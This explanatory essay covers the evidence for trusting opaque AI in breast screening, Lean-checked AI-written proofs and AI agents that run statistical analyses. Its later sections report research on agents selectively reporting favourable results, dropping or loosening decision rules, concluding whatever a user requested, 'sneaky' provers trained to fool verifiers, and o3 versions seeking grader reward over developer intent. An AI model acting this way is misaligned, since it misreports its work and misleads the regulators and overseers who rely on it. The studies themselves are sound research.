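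Another way to handle a disagreement is to order a better test, as drug companies do when two predictions about an impurity conflict. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial of this approach, ScreenTrustMRI, published on 30 November. Radiologists had cleared the mammograms of 1,315 women, but an AI program rated the women as high-risk. The researchers offered an MRI scan to some of them, chosen at random. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had either an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 millimetres, or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. Those rates correspond to only about 3 and 18 women, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. The AI's warning led to another examination, whose images a radiologist could read, rather than replacing the radiologists' reading of the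 mammograms.

### The dispute over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have never insisted on understanding why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, remains uncertain. They relied on evidence that the drugs helped. London applies the same standard to AI. If doctors choose a less accurate model because they can understand it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate model would have avoided. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is proof of some offsetting benefit. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes that phrase and cites some support for London's view from a citizens' jury, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability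 above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the premise that doctors must choose between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that models can be interpretable from the start, often without losing accuracy, especially when the data are tables of meaningful facts. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A few rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predict reoffending about as well.

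Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards with a simpler one, as LIME does. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, and if it doesn't, its explanations are sometimes wrong. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well. The European Medicines Agency sets a similar condition for drug applications.

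Like London, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma tolerate opacity, but they ask for a different kind of evidence. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), they argue that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it usually produces true ones. They judge reliability by technical checks of the software, tests of whether its results hold up under changed conditions, its past successes and failures, and the expert knowledge that went into it. They add that explaining the algorithm would not remove the need for trust, because people would then have to trust the tool used to explain it. But they do not think a reliable result is enough to determine treatment. A doctor who correctly diagnoses a slow-growing cancer, for instance, must still decide whether to treat it.

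Hatherley and colleagues dispute the assumption that a more accurate model leads to better health. A model helps a patient only if a doctor responds correctly to its output, which depends partly on whether the doctor understands it. They accept that doctors may use some opaque tools, as they use some drugs whose workings are unexplained, but argue that a less accurate model could produce better outcomes if doctors used it better. They also argue that if doctors refuse to use black boxes, even out of prejudice, developers have a practical reason to build models that doctors will accept.

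ScreenTrustCAD supports part of this argument, since the radiologists gave the AI's warnings less weight than their colleagues' and may have lost some of its benefit. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) mentions trials in which AI support failed to improve care, such as PROTEUS, a trial of heart scans, and these also support it. But the argument supports testing models in use more than it supports interpretability. MASAI measured the whole process, from the software's score to the radiologist's decision and the woman's diagnosis, and the process worked with an opaque model. To show that a more interpretable model would be better for patients, researchers would have to add a third group to such a trial and use that model to screen it.

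This evidence supports London's position, but that position requires proof of the kind MASAI supplied, and accuracy on a set of stored images is not enough. Most of the dispute is then about how much less accurate interpretable models are, and whether explanations help doctors notice a model's mistakes.

### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Transparent methods often lose almost no accuracy on short tables of patient data. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard method whose weights a statistician can read. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. It looked better only in those with a high risk, for example where researchers had not tested both methods properly on new patients. In 2026, Shao and colleagues also found no gain from flexible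 methods when they adjusted the results of 50 completed trials for patients' baseline data. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for this kind of data, though it may not extend to records that contain years of notes, scans and laboratory results.

Images are different because a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a useful model has to build features from millions of them. In a 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues at Duke and elsewhere measured how much accuracy was lost in breast screening when they used AsymMirai, an interpretable version of Mirai, a neural network that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer. AsymMirai bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breast, and it shows where the largest difference is. The researchers scored both models by how often they ranked a woman who developed cancer above one who did not, where guessing would give 50%. For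 cancers within a year, AsymMirai scored 79% and Mirai scored 84%. For cancers within five years, AsymMirai scored 66% and Mirai scored 71%.

A loss of five points matters, but it may not settle the dispute. London would ask what benefit makes up for it. Rudin could answer that a radiologist can look at the asymmetry and dismiss it if it comes from an old scar or a badly positioned breast, which might recover some of the loss. But AsymMirai is only partly transparent, because a neural network still computes the features it compares.

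ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial in which AI chose the women, allows a rougher comparison with a much simpler measure, breast density. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, a trait that doctors can see on the mammogram and sort into four grades. According to Hall, MRI reduced interval cancers by 4.1 per 1,000 women in DENSE and by 19.4 per 1,000 in ScreenTrustMRI. Part of the gap may reflect the different countries and lengths of follow-up. The gap also depends on how many women each rule selects, because any sensible rule finds more cancers per woman if it selects only those it ranks at highest risk. A fair test would use both rules to select the same number of women from one population. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the images contain information about risk that breast density does not capture.

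### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

Hatherley and colleagues share Rudin's doubts about explanations that developers add afterwards, and say that these often leave out most of what matters. An explanation also differs from a justification. A highlighted area on a scan shows a radiologist where the model found something, but gives little reason to accept the model's conclusion, particularly if the radiologist has looked at the same area and disagrees.

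In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such highlights protect doctors from a bad model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing trouble from short case histories and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a coloured overlay showing the areas that had influenced the model. The researchers deliberately biased other models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without the overlay and by 9.1 points with it. The overlay therefore prevented at most a small part of the loss, and the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance. The overlay could have alerted the clinicians, since it highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with pneumonia.

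More recent evidence from breast screening points the same way, although none of it comes from an experiment on explanations. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists at the consensus discussion had access to the AI's information, and they still cleared 95% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The AI can also mark the wrong place when its overall score is right. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in patients with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI had given 10 of the earlier mammograms an intermediate or elevated score, but in 7 of those it had marked a different part of the breast from where the cancer appeared. A radiologist who checked the mark would have found healthy tissue and had good reason to dismiss the warning, even though the score was in a sense correct.

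The marks may have helped MASAI's radiologists, but the trial can't show whether they did, because everyone in the AI group had the scores, the marks and the new reading rules together. To isolate the effect of the marks, researchers would have to assign some radiologists to work with the score alone.

### New populations and new versions

London's comparison with aspirin is weaker in one respect, because aspirin is always the same molecule, while companies update their software every year or so. The software's effect also depends on the scanners and radiologists it works with. MASAI tested one version of one program with one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women, and most of the radiologists were highly experienced.

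Even the scores depend on the population. ScreenPoint had calibrated Transpara to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% received it. At a clinic with different patients or machines, the same cut-off could send far more or far fewer women to a second reader.

Results from other countries are encouraging but hard to combine.

| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI |
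|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| PRAIM, Germany | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Danish national programme | 8.2 | 7.0 |

The German and Danish figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Neither programme assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gain. In South Korea one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the AI supplemented usual care rather than replacing a reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into an average gain of 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain, but advises against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

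Some groups of patients are too small for even a large trial to show how well AI works for them. MASAI included 2,173 women with a history of breast cancer, but screening found only 18 cancers among them, 10 with AI and 8 without, which is too few to show whether the software works as well for them as for other women. In the study of patients with earlier surgery or biopsy clips, the AI had given the mammogram a low score in 8 of the 18 interval cancers.

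Updates raise a similar problem, because repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every new version would take longer than the version stays in use. Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them and compare their scores with the known outcomes. The comparison will show whether a new version detects the same cancers, but not how radiologists would have acted on its scores.

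Chen and Oberst have worked out when researchers can use an old trial to answer that second question. They assume that a patient's outcome depends on the patient's condition, the output the doctor sees, and the model's general performance, which affects how much the doctor trusts it. They then look for patients in the trial whose output would be the same under the new model.

Their main example is a hospital alarm. Suppose a trial compared no alarm with one that sounds when a patient's risk score passes 60, and the hospital now wants to raise the threshold to 70. The trial covers every case. Patients above 70 received an alarm in one group, and patients below 70 went without one in the other. If the hospital wants to lower the threshold to 50 instead, there is a gap, because nobody with a score between 50 and 60 ever received an alarm. The trial can then give only a range for the average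 outcome. If the new model performs as well overall as the old one:

width of the range = share of patients with an untested output × (best possible outcome − worst possible outcome)

Suppose 10% of patients score between 50 and 60, and 90% of the others survive. Overall survival with the new alarm is then between 81%, if everyone in that range dies, and 91%, if everyone in it survives.

In breast screening, the harmful outcome is so rare that this range is usually too wide to be useful. Suppose an update to Transpara moved 1% of women from a score of 9 to 10 or the reverse, which would change how many radiologists read their mammograms. MASAI never tested those combinations. Without assumptions about which of these women would have an interval cancer, the range spans 10 cancers per 1,000 women, while the two groups in MASAI differed by 0.2 per 1,000. Researchers could narrow the range by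 assuming that a different reading cannot cause cancer in a woman who had none. If 2% of the women whose scores changed had cancer, the range would shrink to 0.2 per 1,000. That could be narrow enough to rule out serious harm from the update, but not to show an improvement.

The method also needs two assumptions about doctors, and both are questionable in breast screening. The first is that a given output never leads to a worse result when it comes from a better model. But doctors may check a better model's output less carefully, so its remaining errors could do more harm, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much. The second is that some "neutral" output, such as no alarm, leaves doctors acting as they would without AI. In MASAI a low score was not neutral, because the researchers wanted it to change how the radiologist read the images. Chen and Oberst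 can do without a neutral output, but they then learn less about the new model from the control group.

A trial can check the first assumption if it includes two models of different quality. If patients for whom both models gave the same output did worse with the better model, the assumption is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models at once, which also leaves fewer untested outputs. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that England's new trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. It is probably large enough to test several models.

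## AI-written mathematical proofs and the programs that check them

Readers can check a mathematical proof without trusting the AI model that wrote it. If a reliable program has checked every step, it doesn't matter which model wrote the proof, how the model found it or how often that model is wrong. The evidence for breast-screening software, by contrast, covers only the version that researchers tested, so each update raises new doubts.

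### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. An author, human or AI, usually writes a proof as a series of commands, which Lean expands into a much longer chain of steps. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The software that produced the steps can be huge and unreliable as long as the kernel is correct, because the kernel rejects any proof with a bad step.

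Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to 2 times a whole number. The proof has three steps:

1. Write the two numbers as 2k and 2m.
2. Their sum is 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
3. Since k + m is a whole number, the sum is even.

Suppose an AI model wrote 2(k × m) in step 2 by mistake. A reviewer who tested the step on 4 and 4 would miss the error, because both versions give 8. The kernel would reject the step, because no rule of arithmetic turns k + m into k × m. The kernel's check covers every pair of numbers, while testing examples, like building a track record, can miss the case that matters.

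An author can still leave a gap in a Lean proof, marked with the word "sorry", or add a convenient axiom, but a program can list every gap and axiom in seconds. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so people also check the proof with a second, independently written kernel.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications. Cutting each matrix into four blocks turns one product into eight products of half the size, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8, or 2³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven block products instead of eight, which lowers the power from 3 to about 2.81, since 2 to the power 2.81 is about 7. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 2026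 researchers had lowered the upper limit to 2.3712.

An internal OpenAI model proved in two stages that the true value is 9/4, or 2.25, though many had expected it to be 2. The model first found a faster method, which OpenAI released in early October 2026. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better.

Mathematicians accepted the first half in the traditional way, by proving it again. Amir Shpilka posted an explanation on 27 October, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026). Three days later Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an independent proof. OpenAI's argument had shown that fast algorithms must exist without constructing one, and Pass wrote one out. The central trick recovers c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating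 it many times reaches any exponent above:

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

Anyone can put numbers into this formula. With c = 10 it gives 2.367, already below the old record, and with c = 100 it gives 2.261. As c grows, the result approaches 2.25. The algorithm has no practical use, because its fixed overhead is enormous.

The second half is harder to absorb. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. It assumes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 and uses that algorithm to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Another part of the proof shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size. Enough rounds of compression would shrink them below that size, so no such algorithm can exist.

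This half was accepted much faster than it was understood. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), written the day after the release, he treated the matter as settled because OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly backed their results with Lean proofs. He now presumes that any proof coming directly from either company is correct unless there is evidence against it. He added that understanding the new proofs might take years.

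That presumption again rests partly on trust in an author, and OpenAI's record shows the limits of that trust. In October the company withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of which had a Lean proof, after someone found a sign error. The exponent result does have a Lean proof, and outsiders can run it. On 5 December *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, reported rebuilding the 257,771-line proof. Two separate kernels accepted it, and the audit found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

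### Two hypotheses that thousands of hours had failed to break

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 9, the first three do. A standard method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inwards from both ends for a pair that cancels it. For a list of n numbers, each search takes about n steps, so the total is about n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard methods take about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists had built a large body of theory on the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

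The evidence for these hypotheses was mostly that many people had tried and failed. A text written in about 2024, and published after the event in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), admits that this "is not mathematical evidence". Each problem also has some 15 to 20 close relatives, and a faster method for one would speed up all of them. That made a faster method look less likely, but it also meant that a single discovery could disprove the hypotheses for the whole group.

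According to *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), an Anthropic employee had asked one of the company's models to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found an algorithm that undermined the assumption behind them, in a session of 16 million output tokens (fragments of text) with no human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and their paper appeared on 5 October. It lowers the running-time exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

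These savings are tiny. Even without its enormous fixed overhead, the algorithm would halve the work for 3SUM only on lists of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. But the hypotheses are still false, because they ruled out any fixed saving, however small.

Experts could follow the argument because its parts were familiar. Researchers already knew how to convert both problems into the task of computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The usual fast method splits that product into smaller and smaller pieces and computes them all. The new algorithm skips every piece that no selected entry needs, and the hard part of the proof is showing that it skips enough of them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other matrix identities and failed. The model made it work with one that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

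The two authors simplified the proof, replaced one of the model's steps with published results and extended the method to related problems. Anthropic had a model write the Lean proof only after the paper was finished. People therefore understood this proof before a machine checked it, the reverse of the order for the lower bound of 9/4.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. If the definition of "even" in the theorem about even numbers were "2 times any fraction", every whole number would count as even. The kernel would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be useless as a result about even numbers.

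Somebody therefore has to read the definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. A tool called Comparator confirms that a Lean proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file, using only the standard axioms. Maier read the file for the 9/4 result and found it short and clear. It defines a program that adds, subtracts and multiplies, with each operation counting as one unit, and states that the best exponent is 9/4. Unlike the Lean statement, the printed theorem also allows division and gives a bound for every matrix size. Omitting division hardly matters, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot improve the exponent in most number systems.

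On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one it had announced. In Anthropic's case, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The article's title is misleading, because Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, checks the logic the same way whoever wrote it. But the comparison with the printed paper does depend on the AI, and copies of one model may share its blind spots. A person who knows the field should read the formal statement before anyone relies on the proof.

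Aaronson is impatient with people who use small mismatches of this kind to deny that AI is solving these problems. His impatience is fair about the missing division, because a known theorem fills the gap, but a person has to read both statements to tell whether a mismatch is small.

### What people lose when nobody understands a proof

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it. When OpenAI released 372 results in October, humans had understood almost none of the proofs, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n)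 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

This doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it does make the theorem harder to use and build on. The 9/4 paper turned out to contain a second major result, a new lower limit on the size of circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI had noticed this result until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. The Lean proof dealt with a special kind of network, and seeing what followed for ordinary circuits required knowledge of the field.

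### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Most reasoning is in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a 2024 paper by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an attempt to train a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a weaker model could check. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process, so that the verifier became harder to fool.

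The helpful solutions also became easier for people to check. Reviewers with little time made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model trained only to be correct. But the model trained to write checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy. If ordinary training had raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example, this method would have raised it to about 70%. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax.

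*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy. One model learns only to get the right answer, and a second learns to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing that answer. Mathematicians who use Lean can do much the same by having a model find a proof by any route and then translate it into Lean. Alex John London objects to giving up accuracy for the sake of explanation, so this approach would suit him better than using a simpler model. The verifier can still make mistakes, however, and the training requires problems with known answers.

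### Which parts of a data analysis can be checked

No program can check a drug's effect the way it can check a proof, because the effect doesn't follow from definitions and axioms. It depends on what happens in patients' bodies, and a trial records only part of that. Lean could verify the theorem behind prognostic covariate adjustment, but not that hospital staff followed the random assignment the theorem depends on. Similarly, a program can confirm that a computer solved a hurricane forecast's equations correctly, but not that the initial measurements were accurate or that the equations included everything that would steer the storm.

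Reviewers can still check much of an empirical analysis without trusting whoever wrote it, even if an AI agent chose and ran the analysis. They can rerun the code on the original data and compare every figure. A second programmer can write the analysis again from the plan alone, and any difference in the results points to an error or an ambiguity. A digital fingerprint of the model file shows whether the sponsor changed it after freezing it. For a short calculation, such as a dose formula, a proof checker can establish that the code gives the specified answer for every permitted input.

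A program can check data handling only in part. If the code drops every patient without a final measurement, a program can count those patients and confirm that the plan allowed their removal, but it can't determine whether they left the trial because the drug had made them ill.

Such checks would have caught the unsupported correlation in Peter Marks's memo on Elevidys, but they would not have settled the dispute over which outcome should count.

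## AI agents that choose and run the analysis themselves

Reviewers can rerun an AI agent's code and confirm every figure, but the code can be correct even when the analysis was badly chosen. An AI agent is a language model that can write and run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. Given a data set and a question, it can clean the data, pick the method and write the conclusion. Biopsy software and hurricane models perform much narrower tasks, and their developers can finalize them before the data arrive.

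Suppose the company with the failed drug trial asks an agent whether the drug worked. The agent will often use a transparent method, such as an ordinary regression that any statistician can repeat, but its choice of that regression over hundreds of others is opaque. The regulator could read every line of the code and still not know what else the agent had tried, or why it preferred this result.

### Twenty-nine teams and one set of football data

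Human analysts have the same freedom. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 combinations of covariates. They had reviewed one another's methods before the final reports, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

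Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed most of the spread in results to an unclear research question, which had led teams to choose different estimands. The results varied much less once the estimand was precise. Researchers can test this explanation with AI agents by fixing the estimand and repeating the analysis thousands of times.

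### How far AI analysts disagree

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this with the football records, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Each agent received a hypothesis and an exact estimand, which for the football data was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand.

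The 3,303 remaining analyses still disagreed. The election question was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely, and the accepted estimates ranged from negative to positive. Agents had to decide how to build the variables, weight the survey and combine election years. So fixing the estimand does not guarantee agreement when the analyst still has many choices.

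*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even the same agent's results on one task varied between runs with identical settings. A sponsor can therefore rerun an AI analyst repeatedly and report the answer it likes best, which locked biopsy software does not allow.

In other experiments, AI analysts varied too little. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeat a study in which 164 human teams had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in stock-index futures. The AI's estimates varied less than the humans' and, on the more complex hypotheses, were also shifted to one side. The AI mostly measured change over time by fitting a straight-line trend, whereas the humans divided more evenly among several methods. It also rarely removed outliers or the unusual trading around market opening and closing. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

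Huang and colleagues call these differences "AI errors" but do not claim that the humans were right. The pattern still matters for anyone who treats agreement between AI analysts as confirmation, because twenty runs of one model may agree due to a shared tendency, which other models from the same company may also have.

*Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real scientific data. In one example, GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme points in a data set, fitted a straight line anyway and reported a highly significant association that depended on those points. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, did not find a significant association. The agent had used a transparent method badly, and a statistician could see the mistake from a plot.

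### What happens when someone wants a particular answer

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. They gave some agents neutral instructions and told others to regard the hypothesis as probably false or as true. They told two further groups to search for the strongest supporting analysis, and also told one of these groups to succeed by any means and keep quiet about it.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
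|---|---|
| Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Search for supporting results | 53% |
| Search by any means and do not mention it | 57% |

The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most demanding instruction than under the most sceptical one, depending on the data set. Expectations alone made only a modest difference. The auditor reduced the gap between the two instructions but did not eliminate it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, so it may have missed some of the same problems as the analysts.

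Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that beliefs had a larger effect. They assigned 20 agents to each side of four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short statement of belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, with no request for any particular result. The agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its final report.

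On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs reported estimates that differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 between human researchers with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 between the agents remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes. The gap also persisted in a version that fixed the target quantity in advance.

According to the records, the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. The results drifted apart as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and the choice of a final model widened the gap further. In one example, two agents found the same small negative association and responded differently, each in a way that a reasonable statistician might have. The agent with anti-immigration views treated it as evidence for the hypothesis, while the agent with pro-immigration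 views attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls.

Reviewers had little chance of noticing the selective reporting, because they saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 models the agent had left out. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field examined 40 of the reports, and a majority passed 31 of them. The reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another about which analyses had serious errors, so their approval is limited evidence of quality.

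*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on the same immigration question and got a different result. The study ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each per instruction. Telling the agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies barely moved the average estimate. This may be partly because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the statistical models an agent ran, while Miao's agents had to pick one. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. The effect of telling an agent what to believe therefore seems to depend on the agent and on how much choice it has over which estimate to report.

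When Alizadeh and colleagues asked directly for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, the effect on one of the two agents was much clearer.

| Agent and instruction | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, asked for support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
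| Codex, asked for support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its written conclusions went from mostly rejecting the hypothesis to almost always supporting it. A regulator could have seen the problem in the table of estimates, but would have been misled by reading only the conclusion. Codex's conclusions mostly stayed the same, so not all capable agents have this weakness.

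Running many analyses and reporting only a favourable one is an old problem, and AI agents make it much cheaper to do. A dishonest sponsor would not need to ask the agent for a favourable answer. If a neutral agent supports the hypothesis in 10% of runs, as Claude Code did, the chance of at least one favourable report in 20 independent runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Miao and colleagues estimate that a run takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1.68, so 20 runs would cost about $34.

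### Whether a plan restrains an AI analyst

The agents in Alizadeh's experiment wrote a plan before they analysed the data. Claude Code's plans implied 20 models on average, but it ran 53. On average, Codex ran about as many as it had planned, though the number varied widely between runs.

Some plans also contained a decision rule, such as declaring support only if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the neutral instruction, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had such a rule. None of those 11 runs ended in support, compared with two of the nine runs without a rule. When the researchers asked for support, only eight plans had a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one ended in support.

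Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly avoided rules rather than weakening them. But their counts imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule ended in support. In one run, the agent adopted a looser rule after seeing that 16 of 18 estimates pointed the right way. A rule offers little protection if the agent writes it after learning which answer its user wants, or can reinterpret it later.

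Plans written by other people seem to work better. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it for good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result.

Agents reproduce an analysis more accurately when they are given more detail about it. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study. Given only a description of the study's methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69% of them and Codex 78%. Given the original code, both reproduced the results almost perfectly. The description had omitted several choices, including how to treat an income of 999,996, which was a code for "no answer" that an agent could mistake for a real income.

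Any list of choices is likely to be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a set of AI analyses in which about a third of 1,120 recovered items did not fit the researchers' fixed list of decisions, and one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. A drug regulator would most need a test of a fully detailed plan, written by outsiders, on an agent under pressure to find a particular result, and none of these experiments included one.

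### The case for relying more on legible methods as AI improves

A more capable analyst makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for people to find. The rate that matters is:

undetected errors = share of analyses with an error × share of those errors that reviewers miss

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of analyses and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Two analyses in 100 then contain an undetected error. If a better agent makes serious errors in only 5% of analyses, but its work is so advanced that reviewers catch only 40% of them, the figure rises to three in 100, so the approved results are less reliable even though the agent is more accurate. On these numbers, people should want methods they can check, or better reviewers, before they accept the better agent's work.

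A good track record may also mean less for an agent than for a hurricane model, because developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that a grader approves. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

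Graders can reliably reward correct answers only if they know what those answers are. Nobody knows a drug's true effect, so someone grading a trial analysis can judge only whether the report looks sound. A model trained on those grades could become better at writing reports that graders approve without becoming equally good at estimating the effect.

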